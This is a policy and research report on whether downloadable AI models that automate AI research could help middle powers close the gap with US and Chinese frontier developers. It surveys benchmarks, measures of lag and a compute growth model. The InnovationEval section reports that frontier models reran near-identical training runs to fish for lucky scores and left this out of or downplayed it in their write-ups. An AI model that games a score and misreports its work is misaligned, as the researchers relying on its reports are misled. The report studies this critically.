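# Open research-automating AI models and the catch-up prospects of middle powers

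## What would it mean for a middle power to catch up?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Other countries buy access to those models or download the ones that developers give away. In the past few years, the models have become useful for AI research. They write the code for experiments, run the experiments and help interpret the results, and some models with these skills are free to download. France, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates have money and working institutions but no leading AI company. The question is whether such models could help these countries catch up with the leaders, or at least stop them from falling further behind.

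### Which states are middle powers

Scholars of international relations don't agree on what a middle power is. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, for states outside the two countries where frontier models come from. (The frontier is the capability of the best AI models in existence; the public frontier counts only the models that companies have released.) In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) turned this usage into a test. A jurisdiction counts as a middle power if, according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The jurisdiction must also have some influence, through a large market, rules that its neighbours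 copy, or a part in international negotiations on AI norms.

France and Canada are the boundary cases. Their best-known developers, Mistral AI and Cohere, both train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold for estimated computing power. The threshold is crude because it is based on the computing power that went into a model rather than how good the model is. An efficient developer could come close to the frontier while staying below the threshold.

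Schwab and colleagues chose their twenty countries partly for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, so including the United Arab Emirates but not Saudi Arabia or Qatar was not a judgment on the two omitted states. Kenya and Nigeria are on the list because both are drafting demanding rules for AI providers. Neither would probably qualify under the definition in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), which requires significant institutional and industrial capacity. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) sorts countries into three tiers, with Britain, France and South Korea in the middle and "follower states" at the bottom.

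Catching up depends more on the capacity to pay for and run a research programme than on influence over regulation. "Middle power" therefore means here a state with substantial economic and institutional capacity that hosts no frontier AI developer. In practice, this covers every state with that capacity except the United States and China, so Saudi Arabia and Qatar count.

### What a download contains

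A trained language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or "weights". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own hardware. As *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) stresses, the term does not imply that the training data, training code or licence would meet a full open-source standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access. At one end, users can only send requests to a model that its developer hosts, as with Anthropic's Claude 4. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 have downloadable weights. At the other end, a fully open release also includes the data and code, with no restrictions on use.

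A government that has a model's weights can run it in its own data centres and train it further on its own material, and no foreign company can switch that copy off. Ukraine, for example, chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis for its national language model. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report explained the choice by saying that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer".

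*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data, and developers rarely release either. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 that they classed as open-source or reproducible met 16.07. Part of that difference follows from the sorting, because access to code and data helped to decide which group a release went into, so the individual criteria are more informative. Developers stated the amount of training data for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases and explained how they had acquired it for five. None of the 27 came with the training code, or with enough information to replicate the data. Disclosure does not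 reliably improve with time either. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases.

One exception comes from Switzerland, a middle power. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) releases the model's weights and training code. It uses only public datasets for training and identifies the version of each.

### What research automation covers

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code and gathering the data), running them, and analysing the results. Research automation is the use of AI models for any of this work. It ranges from a scientist asking a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage.

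*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the same work by job. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and build datasets. Research scientists choose hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. When the workshop met in July 2025, AI helped mostly with the engineers' work.

The research group Epoch AI has since proposed a finer measure in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty research tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 2, the model assists while a person directs the work. At level 3, it does large pieces of the task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects it.

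Anthropic has applied this scale to its own staff's work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or higher, but no part the company measured was fully autonomous, and people still set the broad direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the progression to a career, in which a junior employee carries out a task someone else has specified, a more experienced one works out how to reach a given goal, and a senior one decides which problems are worth working on.

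These figures come from a leading company using its own models, so they mark the upper end of current practice. A ministry that downloads a model gets an older one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026. A model at level 4 also still needs a supervisor who can tell a good result from a bad one.

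### What AI progress is made from

Five inputs matter most.

- Researchers and engineers think of methods, test them and judge the outcome.
- Experiment compute is the computing power that a developer spends on testing ideas. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), it takes most of the compute spending at AI labs. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that follow the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.
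- Training compute is the computing power that goes into the final model.
- Data includes text, but also records of how customers use a product, and simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. The essay *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that the leading companies have an advantage in the last two, because they have the customers and can buy the best simulated tasks under exclusive contracts.
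- Unpublished know-how covers such things as which methods keep working at large scale and which ones failed. Some of it leaks out when researchers change jobs, gossip or work backwards from published results. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

An open model that can do research supplies the labour of researchers and engineers, up to the limits of its skill. It also supplies some data. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where an employee of a frontier company said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand simulated training tasks, far more than he could have built alone. The model helps less with know-how. It can apply published methods, but there is little reason to expect it to know a rival's private methods, and the download does not include its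 developer's record of failed experiments.

An open research-automating model supplies no computing power, and it increases the amount a country needs because every automated researcher runs on chips. This third use of computing power is called inference compute. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned middle powers in early 2025 that even using open models would demand substantial infrastructure.

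### Three different goals

People can mean quite different things by a middle power "catching up", and a model that is adequate for one purpose may be useless for another.

The most ambitious goal is to match the frontier. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* urges "bridge powers" to form a partnership that would reach the frontier and then keep pace with it or even surpass it. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht said that if the frontier matters as much as some people fear, the only sure protection is to have a frontier model of one's own. He estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies roughly $500 billion over four years, and thought it probably would not happen.

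A state could instead try to hold a steady lag, meaning the time since the frontier first reached the level that a given model or country has now. How much a few months' delay hurts depends on what happens next. In Leicht's example, if a factory needs 24 months to bring a new material to market anyway, it hardly matters who identified the material three months earlier. The delay matters more if the leader can patent the discovery first, or if each round of building and testing feeds quickly into the next. Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, since the same number of months is a larger gap in capability when the frontier moves faster.

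A state can maintain such a lag in two ways. It can download each new open-weight model, which requires no AI research of its own and keeps it as far behind the frontier as that model is, but only while developers abroad keep releasing them. Or it can develop its own models, which costs far more for the same position but preserves some ability to advance if the releases stop.

The least ambitious goal is a domestic fallback. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes a case for national models as an "always-on fallback" for times when access to American models is severely limited, though access to the American frontier would remain the priority. The essay's author once worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. The worry about access is practical. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend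 two of its models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which recounts the episode, recommends keeping open-weight models in reserve for such an event. A fallback can lag behind the frontier as long as hospitals, banks and armies can still do their work. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, finds that many governments have yet to work out which of their uses need frontier AI and which can make do with "good enough" models.

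Governments pursue all of these goals under the name of sovereign AI, which covers government-backed efforts to control some of the chips, models or data on which a country's AI depends. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four approaches: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with the United States or China, sharing sovereignty with other states, or hedging with technology from several countries. None of these requires a country to have its own frontier model. Stanford FSI suggests "AI agency" would be a better name, since few governments believe they could do without foreign technology altogether.

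### The hope and the doubt

The hopeful argument is that automated researchers could make up for a shortage of human ones. Few researchers have experience building frontier models, and the companies that employ them can outbid almost any university or ministry. A small country cannot train such people quickly, and it loses many of those it does train. But anyone can copy an open model. Chan and colleagues note that many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel, around the clock and much faster than people, given the computing power to run them. Research labour would then cost little more than the chips and electricity, and a country with a few dozen specialists could direct the work of thousands of automated researchers.

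A newcomer with few excellent researchers would also gain more from these models than the leading companies, which already employ large numbers of them. Better methods get more out of each chip, so extra research labour might make up for some of the missing hardware, and each improved model would be a better researcher than the last. Leicht told Reed that a new laboratory outside the United States would probably need American coding agents to get started, and that Washington or the companies could refuse to provide them. A good enough open model would make such a refusal much less damaging.

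Open models may not help middle powers catch up, mainly because the leaders can use the same automated research labour. Epoch AI argues that efficiency gains help a laboratory with little computing power catch up only if they help it much more than its richer rivals. If both benefit equally, a tenfold gap in computing power is as large a disadvantage as before.

Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a middle power and both run the same automated researcher. The leader can then run ten times as many copies and ten times as many experiments. Before automation, the number of researchers depended on universities, salaries and visas, where a middle power could hope to do well. After automation, it also depends on chips, so the middle power may have exchanged a shortage of people for a larger shortage of computing power. The leader would also have a newer model, because leaders use their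 newest systems internally before releasing them. Epoch AI expects that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed fixed.

How bad this is depends on how far clever work can replace experiments. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a frontier company with a hundredth of its current computing power would probably make less progress than it does today, even if it employed all the world's most brilliant people. The estimate is an informed guess, and a hundredfold handicap is an extreme case.

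The doubt matters most if the goal is to match the frontier, because a middle power then has to gain on rivals who have the same tools and more chips. It matters less if the goal is to keep a steady lag. Open research-automating models may not close the gap, but a country that didn't use them while the leaders did would quickly fall further behind. If the goal is a domestic fallback, the leaders' extra chips hardly matter, as long as the country has enough of its own to run the model when foreign access ends.

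## How well can downloadable models do AI research?

On 3 December 2026, the best model that anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. On a general measure of ability, it was about three months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The gap in research ability is probably larger. Other measurements put open models further behind, and some of the most demanding tests of research ability have covered only closed models.

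### How old is the best open model?

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The analyst takes an open model's score and finds when a closed model first scored as high. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The index puts models from different years on a common scale.

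Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368. The lag is smallest on the day an open model is released and grows by a day every day until the next strong open release. A ministry that takes two months to approve and install a model adds two months to the lag.

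The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on 1 December. A government that ruled out Chinese models would have to accept almost twice the lag. Earlier releases show no steady trend in lag. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95.

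Epoch AI's four-month average gap for early 2026 uses a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

These scores have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, then eight months old, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. A one-month difference between two estimates of the lag may therefore be due only to measurement error.

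### Why do some tests show a longer lag?

An overall score averages over skills, and open models are weaker in some than in others. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity but only matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

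Results also vary within a single skill. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. Including tests on simulated computer networks, the institute put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten, The Decoder reported.

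Kimi K3 did much worse in a joint British and American assessment in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark on which a model must turn a given software flaw into a complete, working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The models and tasks differ too much for a clean comparison with the 70 narrow tasks, but one plausible reading is that open models keep up better on short tasks than on long ones, such as research projects, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

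Developers can also prepare a model for a test. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found open models about four to six months behind on tests with public questions, and about eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer can deliberately tune a model towards a well-known test. Either would raise scores on public tests more than it raised ability.

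The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower the score. The forum analysis also counts differently from Raschka. It measures the time between a closed model passing a threshold on a benchmark, usually set every five percentage points, and an open model passing the same threshold. A new open model that passes several thresholds at once gets a separate lag for each, including some that closed models passed long ago. Kimi K2.5 got a lag of about ten months on one threshold, although the model overall was less far behind. So the "eight to ten months" and Raschka's 64 days contradict each other less sharply than they seem to.

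The private figure is probably the better guide to research ability, because research involves new questions whose answers a model can't have been trained on.

### What about models that companies have not released?

All of these measurements compare open models with publicly available closed models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company's own researchers use a new model for three months before its release, an open model that matches it 64 days after release is about five months behind what those researchers had. Open-weight developers may also hold their models back for a while, but a middle power can't download those models until they are public. Each published lag is therefore a minimum estimate of how far a middle power is behind the people building the next generation of models.

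Outsiders can't say how much to add. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and could help rival companies move faster.

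METR's broad conclusion is public. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. If frontier progress is now twice as fast, a three-month lag covers about as much progress as a six-month lag did before.

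### How do open models do when there is a score to beat?

Most tests of research ability give the model a number to improve and let software check the result. In one task from Vals AI, a company that tests models, the model has to write a program that compresses 100 megabytes of Wikipedia as far as possible. It gets 24 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, without internet access. The baseline solution needs 2.92 bits for each byte of text, and a strong existing program needs 1.24. The grader runs the submitted program again on a clean machine, checks that it restores every byte, and counts the size of the program as well as the compressed text.

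Kimi K3 has done well on DeepRSI, a benchmark of 15 machine-learning research tasks from the start-up hillclimb. A model has 48 hours, without internet access, to plan the research, write the code and improve the result by itself. According to TMTPost's *全球RSI最新榜单*, a Chinese news report from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 came first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second and Kimi K3 third, ahead of closed models such as Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kimi K3's run cost $159, about a quarter of what Fable 5.1's cost.

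This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to do research with a downloaded model. However, a ranking does not show how close third place was to first, and 15 tasks is a small sample. The models also had no internet access, so the test left out reading other people's work, which is a large part of real research. But a newer model in Kimi K3's family was available by the end of the year.

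Some teams have trained open models specifically for AI research. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one, *Frontis-MA1*, for machine-learning engineering, the work of building and tuning a model for a given task. With its search software, the model scored 71.21% on the paper's main test. That was higher than GPT-5.5's score in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and close to the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

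The team also measured how much the search software and the specialised training each contributed, using scientific problems kept out of training. The software raised the share of problems on which the system matched the best known result from 20% to 50%. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one, while keeping the same software, raised the share to 70%. The team released both the weights and the software, so a university in Seoul or Abu Dhabi could train the system further for its own field.

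Software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, helps in other work too. It gives the model tools, keeps notes for it and controls when it tries again. *RSIAgent* (2026) describes a harness that lets models explore an unfamiliar environment first and reuse what they learned there. Using GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the system beat GPT-6 Astra's reported scores on two general tests of AI agents, by 6.4 points on the first and 2.6 on the second. These scores include credit for partly finished tasks, and the system fully completed only 43% of the tasks on the first test and 51% on the second. Neither test is about AI research, and a closed model might gain as much from the same harness. But the result shows that a user can get considerably better performance from a downloaded model without retraining it.

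Models do worse when the task is to find a better method, even if software can still check the answer. MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 fields of machine learning. In each, a model must improve a known system by changing only a small part of the code, and the benchmark compares the result with what human experts achieved. 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), a Chinese press report, called the strongest models' results "not optimistic". An older benchmark, *InnovatorBench*, had found a similar weakness in both open and closed models. GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2, Claude 4 and GPT-5 showed promise on research tasks that mostly needed code, but struggled where a small error in the algorithm could ruin the result.

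### What happens when the model has to find the idea?

Almost all the evidence on harder research comes from closed models. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can do a whole research project, from the first idea to the final analysis. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI. The models had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model after pretraining. Epoch compared their results with those of a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

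Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. This remaining gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A laboratory that trusted either write-up would have adopted a technique that was useless or already known. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all the models' research, which removes part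 of the benefit of using them.

Epoch then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Astra got the best score of all by partly rebuilding the human technique. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the leading models of 2026 could not always reproduce a method they had been given. This matters more for middle powers than the failure to invent one, because much of catching up consists of making other people's published methods work.

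*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) removed the target number. It used the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was about detecting when a certain kind of neural network fails. A system built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for GPUs, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what the system wrote.

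They gave the paper on personality 2 out of 6 and the paper on failures 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The system did all the engineering without human help, ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But it tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided that they had failed, and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both projects it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

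The system had the money and feedback to do better. Both projects ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The system regularly sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but it responded mostly by adding caveats to the text.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, some experts blamed the harness and thought tighter controls would fix some of the faults. Kirgis and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Nearly all the same failures appeared. Both models now have successors, so the exact grades are out of date, but Epoch's October results make it unlikely that the problem has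 gone away.

The evidence on honesty is mixed. According to Huxiu's report, the system in the NeurIPS experiment caught its own fabrications and did not look for loopholes, whereas the models in Epoch's test knowingly exploited random variation between runs. The task may explain the difference, because Epoch's models had a score to raise and repeating runs was an easy way to do it.

METR's latest evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier tests. Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations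 of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) conclude in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" take over Epoch's jobs.

Company data also suggest that benchmarks make models look more independent than they are in practice. A common measure of independence is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark estimates of this length with internal company figures. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, unlike much of the work in an AI lab.

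OpenAI, however, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from what The Decoder calls a fairly underspecified prompt, and said this saved its researchers several weeks. As Kirgis and colleagues note, the 81-page technical document accompanying the release does not mention Sol's contribution, so outsiders know little about how much help Sol had. Post-training a small model with established methods is also a more familiar task than inventing a method, but it is close to what many national AI programmes would want.

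InnovationEval and the NeurIPS experiment tested only models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Raschka's figures allow a rough guess about downloadable models. Ergo has the same overall score as Fable 5, whose technique achieved nothing in InnovationEval. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same overall score as Fable 5.1, which stopped before it had rebuilt the published technique. If overall scores predict research performance, the best downloadable models would fail in much the same way. They lag further behind on private benchmarks, which suggests that they would do somewhat worse.

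### What can a middle power leave to a downloaded model?

Downloadable models can do a good deal of the programming in AI research. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular toolkit for building websites, and ran each task three times. Kimi K3, a downloadable model, succeeded in 90% of its runs, and the two best closed models succeeded in 92%. Debugging, connecting components and writing tests are much the same in research code as in website code, though the two differ in other ways.

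A downloaded model can also search for improvements when a research team has decided what to measure and a computer can check the results quickly. Suitable tasks could include making a training program faster, tuning a small model for a national language or building a better filter for training data. DeepRSI and *Frontis-MA1* are the best evidence that downloaded models can do this, and each attempt costs little. The team should keep a separate test set that the model never sees, because repeated runs will otherwise turn up improvements that are only luck.

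It is worth having a downloaded model try to rebuild a published method, but it may well fail, and a specialist has to compare the result with the original paper. People should still choose the research programme and decide when an approach has failed or a result is good enough to build on. This probably puts a downloaded model at about level 3 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 for much of the engineering, meaning that it does large pieces of a task under close direction. Its level would be lower for complete research projects.

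All of this evidence comes from fairly small experiments. The OpenRSI Index, a benchmark still in preparation, takes its tasks from real projects in which researchers developed open models. A single run of one sample task, in post-training, needs 20,864 H100-hours. That is about 21 hours on a thousand chips, and seven times the computing that Epoch allowed each model in InnovationEval. A model that finds improvements by trying hundreds of variations can do so cheaply on one chip, but a country may be able to afford only a few attempts at the size of a real training project.

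## If everyone can run an automated researcher, does computing power decide the race?

Computing power largely decides how far a country can get with its own research. It has much less effect on the quality of the AI models the country can use, as long as someone else keeps releasing good ones. A simple growth model from economics explains the difference. It also shows how a lag of only a few months could become a very large gap in capability.

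### How many automated researchers fit on 10,000 chips?

The answer depends on the size of the model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes up 4 bits, one copy fills 1.4 terabytes. Eight AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold that, with 136 gigabytes left over. A running copy usually needs more memory, because the chips must also store intermediate results for all the text in a task, and research tasks involve a lot of text. So 10,000 chips can hold at most about 1,250 copies, leaving no chips for experiments.

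One copy can work on several tasks at once, though it does each a little more slowly, so 1,250 copies could do the work of more than 1,250 researchers. Total output still increases with the number of chips.

Suppose the country gives half its chips to experiments, leaving 625 copies to share 5,000 chips. The sample task from the OpenRSI Index took 20,864 H100-hours, so at H100 speed the country could run fewer than six such experiments a day. Newer chips are faster and most experiments are smaller, but the automated researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Even Moonshot ran so short of chips that it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026.

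Running a model of a given quality takes less computing power over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate, based on the prices of open-weight models, which implies that the computing power needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls by about two-thirds each year. If the same holds for research, 10,000 chips could do about three times as much work of the same quality a year later, but the leader's chips would gain just as much.

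### What does extra research labour achieve?

Economists have long modelled research as a process in which effort produces ideas, and ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI. When software efficiency, A, doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model to a given level. By 2026, better methods had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of about 700.

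The growth model has one main equation:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. In the long run, efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort.

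Research effort combines labour, L, which can be human or automated, with experiment compute, K. A common formula gives them equal weight:

R = [½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to R = 2LK/(L + K). If L and K both start at 1, R is also 1. As labour grows without limit while K stays at 1, R approaches 2. Unlimited free researchers would only double research effort, because they would all be waiting for experiments.

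Extra labour increases research effort much more when the elasticity (σ) is higher. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and experiment compute does not, again starting with L equal to K. At σ = 1, the formula becomes R = √(LK).

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times | 2 times |
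| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

The elasticity greatly affects how much a country gains from automation, but it has less effect on the country's position relative to a leader who also automates. In every row, ten times as much of both inputs gives ten times the research effort. Once most research labour is automated, a leader with fifty times the chips has fifty times as much of both inputs, and therefore fifty times the research effort, whatever the elasticity.

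Automation can therefore widen the gap. Suppose the leader starts with five times as many human researchers as a middle power and fifty times as many chips. With σ = 1, the leader's research effort is about 16 times as large. If automated researchers then take over nearly all the labour on both sides, the leader's advantage rises to 50 times, even if the middle power's effort has grown greatly.

### How far behind would an isolated country fall?

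A country with a fiftieth of the leader's computing power (a round number for illustration) would settle about 3.6 years behind if it got neither models nor methods from abroad. This estimate uses Cunningham and colleagues' value of about 1 for λ/β, which they chose because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. At that value, a fiftieth of the research effort ends up producing a fiftieth of the software efficiency, and the leader's efficiency takes ln 50 / ln 3, or about 3.6, years to grow fiftyfold.

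The country also has a fiftieth of the leader's training compute. Its effective compute, which is software efficiency multiplied by training compute, is therefore 2,500 times smaller than the leader's. But the leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year, so the country is still 3.6 years behind. It has as many chips now as the leader had 3.6 years ago, and it uses them about as efficiently as the leader did then.

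A different value of λ/β would change the gap in efficiency but not the number of years the country is behind, which depends on how fast computing power grows. If compute doubled each year instead of tripling, and the country still had a fiftieth of it, the country would end up 5.6 years behind.

The country would fall that far behind gradually. Suppose it starts with the leader's current software and then open releases stop. With λ and β both equal to 1, its own research improves its software by 4% in the first year, while the leader's software triples in efficiency. It is almost a year behind after one year, 2.6 years behind after three, and 3.4 years behind after five. Its progress is slow at first because it is trying to improve on methods that took fifty times its resources to find.

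Most countries are not isolated, though, because they can read papers, hire people who have worked elsewhere and download models. If a country could use all the leader's methods immediately but had to train its own models, only the shortage of training compute would hold it back, and its lag would halve. If it can download models, its own computing power has no effect on the lag.

| What the country gets from abroad | Leader has 10 times the compute | 50 times | 100 times |
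|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 years behind | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| All the leader's methods, but no models | 1.0 year | 1.8 years | 2.1 years |
| Each new open-weight model | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |

The first two rows come from the growth model, with compute and efficiency both tripling each year. The last row uses Raschka's and Epoch AI's measurements of the lag behind the best public models. Even if those measurements understate the lag by half a year, downloading beats the other two options by a wide margin at fifty times the compute. A national programme that trains everything itself would need another reason to accept the longer lag, such as insurance against the end of open releases.

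Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, also advises middle powers against developing their own frontier models. It recommends that they secure access to American models, partly by building data centres for the companies that make them.

### Who gains when AI becomes cheaper to build?

Better software makes a given capability cheaper, which seems to help countries with small budgets. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers afford any given level of performance, from a performance effect, which gives every developer better performance for the same money.

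In one illustration, the developer with the largest budget reaches a capability first. After further gains in efficiency, a developer with a moderate budget can also train a model that has it. By then, the same gains have taken the large developer to a substantially higher level. The smaller developer eventually reaches every capability the larger one had, but always later.

A country that wants a domestic fallback for its hospitals and banks benefits from the access effect, because the performance it needs is fixed and keeps getting cheaper to reach. Open-weight releases strengthen this effect, since the developer has already paid for the training and the country pays only to run the model. Neither effect does much for a country trying to match the frontier, because the frontier advances too.

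Small developers may also benefit less from new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining methods improved efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. If so, a country that copied all the leader's methods would still fall further behind than the table suggests, because some of those methods would do little for the smaller models it could train.

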